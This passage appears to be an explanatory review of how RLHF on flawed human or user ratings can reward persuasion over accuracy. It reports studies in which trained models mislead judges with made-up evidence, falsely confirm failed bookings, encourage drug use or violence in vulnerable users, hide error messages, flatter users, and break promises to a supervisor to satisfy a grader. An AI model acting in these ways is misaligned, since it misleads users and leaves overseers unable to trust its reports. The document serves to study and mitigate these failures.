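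Judges can be good enough even if they also reward something irrelevant. In Gans's model, training multiplies the probability of each quality level by one factor for quality and another for the irrelevant feature. If that feature is equally common at every quality level, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. For example, a preference for a certain greeting would do no harm if good and bad answers were equally likely to begin with it. The same holds for sycophancy: if agreeing and correcting answers have the same distribution of scores, training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged. Zero covariance between agreement and the score guarantees this only for very weak training.

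Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result for errors that are independent of quality and not heavy-tailed. If quality has no upper limit, average quality then grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. The bell curves from the discussion of regressional Goodhart are an example, in which each unit of t adds one point of quality.

Independence is a demanding condition, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors violate it. They think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models seem to have light tails. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, stricter selection may not keep raising quality. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors about those between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go to middling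 answers that people happened to overrate. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected answers settles at a finite level (Kwa and colleagues give 0, though the calculation yields 1), even though there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be.

A confident starting model also offers some protection. The formula for weak training contains p(1 − p), where p is how often the model agrees with a false claim. This factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the model stays sure of its facts whatever the user believes. But strong training can overcome this. If every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one, which corresponds to judges choosing it 62% of the time, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of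 agreement by about 148. That would raise a 1% rate of agreement to 60%, and only a model that never agrees with the false claim is safe at every setting of β.

Developers cannot determine which of these cases they are in from comparisons alone, because every condition involves true quality or which answers are wrong. Checking a sample of the starting model's answers against an independent standard would help, but in Gans's example the correlation in that check is 0.88. Developers would have to repeat the check on the policy's new answers during training, since the average score keeps rising throughout.

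## Do models trained on approval learn to mislead people?

The formulas imply that training on flawed judgements can make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. To test this, researchers need people to judge a policy's answers before and after training, and a way to check the answers without relying on those people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, used both and reported a large effect, but other researchers later found serious faults in how the team had trained its policies.

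### More approval, no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people had determined the correct answer without a time limit. In the second, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

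The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and Deepseek-Coder for the programs. The team trained them with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. For the questions, it tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team designed a reward that imitated the judges. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two human judges.

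Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

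| | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward model, judges did worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed.

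Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two question experiments and for 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result either. The judges also put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The judges' comments suggest that before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers sometimes defended one option and then the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and their made-up evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

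As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on R*, rewarding only correct answers and programs. Correctness rose, while approval and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before or not at all. The persuasive mistakes therefore came from the flawed reward, not from PPO itself. The team also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the team's own policies.

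### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained policies each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that neither reward model received the story when scoring answers about it. Each received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it. The policy received only part of the story, because the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, although Llama 2 can process about 4,000. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged 86–88% of the shortened passages insufficient to determine the answer.

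These faults make the flat accuracy on questions unsurprising. If a policy can work out 13% of the answers and has to guess the rest, it will be right at most about 57% of the time, so persuasion was almost the only thing it could still improve.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

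According to the re-examination, the original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately to make the set-up realistic, and that human judges in earlier work had not read the whole story either. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentioned these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work had other aids for checking an argument. They consider both faults major bugs that a developer would normally try to avoid.

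The re-examination repeated only one of the three experiments and had no human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired policy's remaining mistakes had become more convincing. If judges accepted 70% of its wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, and 47% before training, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to about 20%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

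The repairs also do not fully isolate the cause. Chandna and colleagues ran a version that kept their other changes but again withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text held it down. They counted this run as free of reward hacking because they defined reward hacking as a rising score with falling accuracy. But Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises while accuracy stays about the same, and a run in which the score rises and accuracy hardly moves does not contradict that.

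The human verdicts are still good evidence. People who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after training than before, and this is true whether or not the policy could have found the right ones. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to fool people, even if nobody intends it to, when its reward comes from something that cannot check the facts. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. In the repaired experiment, being right was evidently a good way to get a high score, and the policy learned to be right more often.

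The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the reward worked as the team intended. However, limiting programs to 384 tokens may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, 48% more than before. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These are faults of presentation, so counting them doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, but a hurried judge would tend to miss unverified claims and paltering.

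### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025. Users had liked the update in tests, but by Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, added that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

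According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

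A small change in weighting can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on the user signal. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the user signal, the flattering answer is 0.25 points behind overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.25 points ahead. The main signal still penalises flattery by the same 0.5 points, but the user signal now outweighs that penalty. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

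Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their responses with those of others, people seemed to like the update. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

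The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward because they also partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tended to overrate agreement, the test results would improve along with the training score. The expert testers compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted from it, which is closer to R*.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That may help when people later regret advice they liked, but not when they never learn that the advice was bad.

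The episode shows that approval diverged from quality in a widely used product, at least by OpenAI's own standard. It cannot show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because several things changed at once.

Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users did so for about one message in a thousand. Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts increased by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

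The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. These scores are also proxies, because they came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Their decline shows that users and annotators were rewarding partly different things, but it does not prove that the answers became worse for users.

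When Han and colleagues trained the model too hard on predicted hearts, it kept ending its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This looks like an error in the reward model, which seems to have learned to score goodbyes highly because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The 28% increase is different because it came from real users, not the reward model's predictions.

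### Why users' ratings differ from annotators'

Paid annotators follow written guidelines and usually compare two answers to somebody else's question, whereas users follow no guidelines and rate a single answer to their own question, if they rate it at all. Users know better what they wanted, but they also have more reason to welcome agreement and reassurance. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Some users also give misleading ratings on purpose.

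Developers still have good reasons to use these user ratings, which cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is meant to serve. Annotators represent those people imperfectly, so replacing users with annotators removes one source of error but introduces another.

A conversation also contains information about the user but normally none about the annotator who will judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects a model's use of that information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ratings from users simulated by language models. The simulations covered conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

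Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because these simulated users rewarded it for supporting what they already wanted to do.

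The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose that an encouraging reply earns 1 point from vulnerable users and loses 1 point with everyone else. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two groups, the reply's average score is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -0.96$$

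and training makes it rarer. If vulnerable users reveal themselves through what they write, the average score on their prompts is +1. The policy has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so the other 98% of users do not offset this. Annotators' weaknesses can affect training only if they are common enough to move the average, unless the annotators hold the conversations themselves and so reveal something about who they are.

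A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can supply more of these cues. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Williams and colleagues found such behaviour hard to prevent or detect. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, had little effect on the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable. When the team used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model in the booking task stopped lying about completed bookings but began trying to talk users out of booking.

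No real users took part, and the researchers deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble. The simulated users in the booking and therapy tasks rewarded harmful behaviour because of how the team set them up. The study therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise them from their messages, but not how many such users exist. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

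### Learning what a grader rewards

The policies in these experiments learned specific ways to earn a high score, such as warm goodbyes or false confirmations. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how reward-seeking changed while OpenAI trained its o3 model to solve problems.

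A model that does what its grader rewards usually looks the same as one that does what its developers want, because developers try to make the two agree. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopts the style it was taught the grader prefers, both are following the grader.

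The researchers repeated this at four stages of the capability training, before o3 had any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to every authority it read about.

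The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

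These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. The measurement did pass two checks. It usually identified which authority the researchers had trained other models to please, and it found more reward-seeking in two models that a separate organisation had trained to cheat on programming tests. But the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the study is not direct evidence about training on human approval.

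In a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests in its code without knowing what a grader is, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The difference matters when developers fix a fault. If a reward model scores goodbyes too highly, correcting those scores removes the reason to keep saying goodbye. A reward-seeking model, which acts on its beliefs about the grader, could respond to the same correction by learning what the new grader prefers, including any mistakes the people behind it still make.

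## Can quality be inferred from flawed judgements?

Some researchers hope to correct human judgements the way someone might correct a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high, by subtracting the error. If R-human is R* plus a judging error, developers who can estimate the error can remove it and go on collecting ordinary comparisons. Whether this works depends on how much they already know about the error.

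### Correcting a known bias

Length is the simplest case, and Chatbot Arena's adjustment for style in rankings can also be applied to reward models. The developer fits a length term alongside the score, then drops the length term and trains the policy on the score alone. If the length term is worth 0.5 points per 100 words, an answer 200 words longer than a rival with the same score wins 73% of comparisons. Dropping the length term makes the two equal.

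As with the rankings, this can remove too much. Perhaps 0.3 of that 0.5 comes from the extra explanation in longer answers, and only 0.2 is a mistake. The comparisons determine the total but not the split, so the developer has to find the split another way, such as by checking whether longer answers are more often correct. The developer also has to stop the score itself from tracking length, since a neural network can learn to estimate a text's length.

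For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues followed their analysis of how training amplifies the bias with a correction. They considered every policy that agrees with a user's false claim no more often than the starting model does, and looked for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Training finds that policy if the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer:

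$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. Suppose again that every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. The penalty is then 0.5, and a model that initially agrees 1% of the time stays at 1%, whereas ordinary training with β at 0.1 would raise that to 60%. All agreeing answers to a prompt lose the same amount, so training still favours the higher-scoring answers within each group.

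The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce it in a model that was already sycophantic. Calculating the penalty separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average. They derived the correction but did not train a model with it.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had earlier tried much the same thing in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that recognised sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity as it scored them. They then subtracted the probe's output from the reward and used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

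Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy by how much the user's opinion changed the feedback. For example, Starling-LM, an open language model, gave more positive feedback than usual 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, but only 7% of the time when the user disliked it. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more answers widened this gap without the penalty and narrowed it with the penalty. A smaller reward model, trained only on AI-generated comparisons, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not try reinforcement learning, and they left for later work how much the penalty reduces other kinds of quality.

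Reinforcement learning would test the detector much harder, because it changes the answers the detector has to classify. Suppose the detector in the half-point example misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps those that support the false claim by leaving out the evidence against it. These answers escape the penalty and keep their half-point lead. Agreement then rises from 1% to about 14%, and the detector misses nearly all of the agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues expect this problem, since users often imply their views and models can endorse them through selective framing. They warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that training against it risks exploiting its errors.

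The developer must also know which of the users' claims are false. Papadatos and Freedman first trained their probe on survey questions about opinions, and it learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They had to add examples in which the user and the model were both wrong about a known fact. To correct for sycophancy, the developer therefore needs some of the information about R* that the original comparisons lacked.

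Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, extended the idea to many biases at once. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. Each comparison then receives its own weight w in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

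The constants θ and k set where the weight starts to fall and how steeply. When w is close to 0, the formula predicts about 50% whatever the scores are, so the suspect choice hardly affects training. The judge examines both the question and the answer the person chose, so a correct answer to a tricky question keeps its weight.

Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before training, about 2% after ordinary training on these labels, and 68% after training with the weights. The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with ordinary training, the weights raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55%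 of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge usually got backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those. That correction isn't possible for the errors in real preference data that nobody has identified, because there are no labelled examples of them.

### Two explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why a developer without a list of people's biases cannot infer both their values and their errors from data alone. In their model, an observer sees only a person's behaviour, which a planner produces from a reward function. The reward function contains what the person values, and the planner contains all of the person's biases.

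Their argument applies to comparisons. Even unlimited comparisons determine only how often people choose each answer over the others. These frequencies fix R-human up to an additive constant. But R-human is the sum of R* and the judging error, and the comparisons cannot separate the two. Any proposed values of R* fit the data perfectly given some pattern of errors.

Take a question about the dose of a medicine. Answer A states one dose confidently, answer B gives a different dose with some hesitation, and 73% of people choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 1 point higher than B's. At least two explanations fit:

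| Explanation | Quality of A minus quality of B | Judging error in favour of A | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the right dose, and people judge it correctly | +1 | 0 | 73% |
| B has the right dose, and A's confidence misleads people | −1 | +2 | 73% |

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time. They may have judged correctly that A is better, or A's confidence may have misled them. Both explanations have the same loss on any set of comparisons, so a million more choices would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide between them. Yet the policy should learn to give A if people judged correctly, and B if they were misled.

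Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of values and planner. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One describes a person who values nothing and happens to behave this way, and another describes a person who values exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. In the dose example, the simplest explanation is also that people make no errors, which is what ordinary RLHF assumes.

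Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot even rule out the opposite of their true values. If a person tries to get what they value and mostly succeeds, the same behaviour fits someone who values the reverse and mostly fails in a way that produces the same actions. The second description needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the first.

The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible description of human values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would need to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem with reversed values does not depend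 on this conjecture.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result for people who choose repeatedly and learn from what happens. For example, if an option works half the time and a user remembers 40% of its failures as successes, it will seem to that user to work 70% of the time. If the user misperceives every option by the same rule, their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really work as often as the biased user's seem to. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them.

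### What can break the tie

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about when someone is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people judge better with more time, or that a person who changes her mind after seeing proof of her error was wrong before. Assumptions this modest would settle the dose example. If most of the judges switched to B after seeing a reference book, we could conclude that A's confidence had misled them.

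Outside data can do the same on a larger scale. A developer could check a sample of answers against reference books, find that a confident tone adds 2 points to the scores of wrong answers, and subtract 2 points from every confident wrong answer. But a developer who already knows that an answer is wrong hardly needs the correction, so to be useful it has to work on unchecked answers, which are often the hardest to judge. Tone might mislead people more on those answers because they have less else to go on, or less because they are more careful. The developer can't tell which from the checked sample, and has to assume that the error stays the same.

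How much an observer can infer from someone's choices depends heavily on what the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to find how much better it is. The observer can recover the values themselves under the stronger assumption that the viewer's estimates approach the truth and that the viewer picks each option at a rate that depends in a known way on its estimated value.

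Under both assumptions, the person experiences the true reward after each choice and learns from it. That is reasonable for films, since viewers notice when they are bored, but not for a contractor who never learns that the tax rate she approved was wrong.

Intervening can reveal more about a user's bias than only observing their choices. Biechy and colleagues showed that deliberately making an option fail enough times in a row exposes confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user who is already confident in it and strongly biased keeps choosing it. The test can fail for a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure responds to a run of failures as anyone else would. Developers can intervene in a labelling project by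 planting flawed answers, but then someone must know where the flaws are.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some errors are easier to model because their cause is obvious. An AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a short log, so the user's judgement depends on what they believe happened out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF does in such cases.

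Suppose that an installation fails. If the error appears in the log, the user values the outcome at −5. If the agent suppresses the error message, the true value falls to −6, because the user no longer knows about the failure. A user who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried the installation, an outcome worth 0. The user therefore rates the outcome at its expected value of −0.6, so suppressing the error raises the rating by 4.4 points. Suppression would lower the rating only if the user thought that a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

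Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that gets better ratings by making people overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to keep people from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard she worked last week and leaves no time to plan the coming week. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, they prove that the policy that looks best has at least one of these faults if it is not really the best and the best policy does not look best.

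If developers knew what judges believed, they could take those beliefs into account. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that a judge who sees o gives to s. The judge's rating reflects

$$G_{\text{judged}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Comparisons reveal the left side, up to a constant, so a developer who knows B can try to solve for G. Sometimes there is only one solution, but there can be many. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If judges think the two cases equally likely and value what they see at 5, both kinds of success could be worth 5, or success with error messages on could be worth 1 and success with them off 9. A reward model that learned the values 1 and 9 would teach the agent to switch off error messages, even though the developer had described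 the judges' beliefs perfectly.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two toy installation tasks with a simulated judge. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the corrected version found it in three. In one of those three, more than one solution fitted the ratings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when only one solution exists, a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small mistake about the values.

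Nobody forms probabilities for every possible sequence of commands, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, proposed modelling a few features that people care about. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching a video rated it well because they thought it was holding the ball. If the developer knows what the viewers believed, the good rating becomes evidence that people value grasping, and the developer can reward grasping instead of hovering.

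The same approach could separate values from mistakes in written answers. Say that a judge gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for clarity. She believes that a clear but false answer is accurate, so she gives it 3. A developer who knew her beliefs could work out both values from her ratings and rescore the answer by its real features, which would give it 1. This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she thought that every clear answer was accurate and every unclear one false, the developer could learn that accuracy and clarity were worth 3 points together, but not how many points each was worth. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply the features, but they describe this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

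Even when the judge's values are known, someone still has to check whether the answer is accurate. Modelling her beliefs explains what her rating meant, but it doesn't show whether the tax rate in the answer is correct.

### Asking the model what it knows

The model that produced the answer may already have this information. A model that writes a program with a bug no reader would notice might still represent the bug internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of extracting such information.

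Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks unchanged. A system that predicts the picture well may represent the theft internally, but its prediction would still show the diamond. The developers therefore train a second component, a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people know the answer.

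At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system represents about the vault into plain language. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera picture would say. Their answers are identical wherever people judge correctly, so no label in the training data favours the honest translator. The answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the developers most need the truth. As in the dose example, the data fit both possibilities equally well, but here the unknown is how the reporter works.

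Simplicity may again favour the wrong candidate, because a powerful system may already contain a good model of how people think, while translating its own concepts into human ones could be complicated. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies, such as penalising reporters that are complex or slow, and for each one found a possible case in which it fails. Because they were looking for worst cases, their counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, not that they will fail in systems people build. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

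Wen and colleagues found a similar problem when a detector that had caught deliberate flaws in code was almost useless against flaws that arose through RLHF. A detector can only learn from correctly labelled examples.

### Staying uncertain about the target

If the data leave several targets possible, a system could keep track of all of them instead of committing to one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. Suppose someone designs a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward gives no reliable guidance about whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so a cautious robot goes around it.

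A reward model could apply the same caution to a 2,000-word answer if people had compared only answers of up to 300 words. This would help with modelling error, but not much with judging error. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. That assumption is wrong if people prefer confident falsehoods among the answers they compared.

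Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, build uncertainty about a person's preferences into the machine's objective. The person and the machine share the goal of satisfying those preferences, but only the person knows what they are, so the machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. For example, if an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm, acting without asking is worth 2 points on average. If the machine asks first, and the person blocks the action whenever it would be harmful, the average is 6.

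But if harmful actions look so good that the person approves all of them, asking is worth 2 points again, the same as not asking. A machine that assumes the person is reliable would also be certain that the action was safe. The person in an assistance game can make mistakes, but the machine needs a roughly correct model of those mistakes, which the comparisons cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

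A machine could also be uncertain about the person's mistakes. In the dose example, if both explanations are equally likely, the expected difference in quality between A and B is zero, so the machine has no reason to favour either. This would prevent training from amplifying a mistake, but it would also prevent any improvement. Without any assumptions about people's errors, caution cannot guarantee much. Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever policy a machine follows, some possible set of human values makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

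### Fundamental or tractable?

Researchers disagree about which of these obstacles better engineering could remove. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones. The tractable problems include careless mistakes and judges who see only part of what happened. The fundamental ones include answers that mislead judges and tasks that people cannot judge well even with full information and plenty of time.

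"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and some cases fit both categories. According to the paper, limited time or attention can amount to partial observability even when all the information is available. If a contractor overlooks a division by zero in a persuasive proof, the problem is tractable if her ten-minute limit caused the mistake and fundamental if the persuasive writing did. Both probably contributed.

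In *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert questioned how the paper labelled the problems. He called the attempt to sort them "bold", given how fast machine learning was changing, and thought that many of the labels were "flipped" from a technical perspective, though he did not specify which. He also objected that the paper presented faults of the current technical set-up as problems for the future of RLHF.

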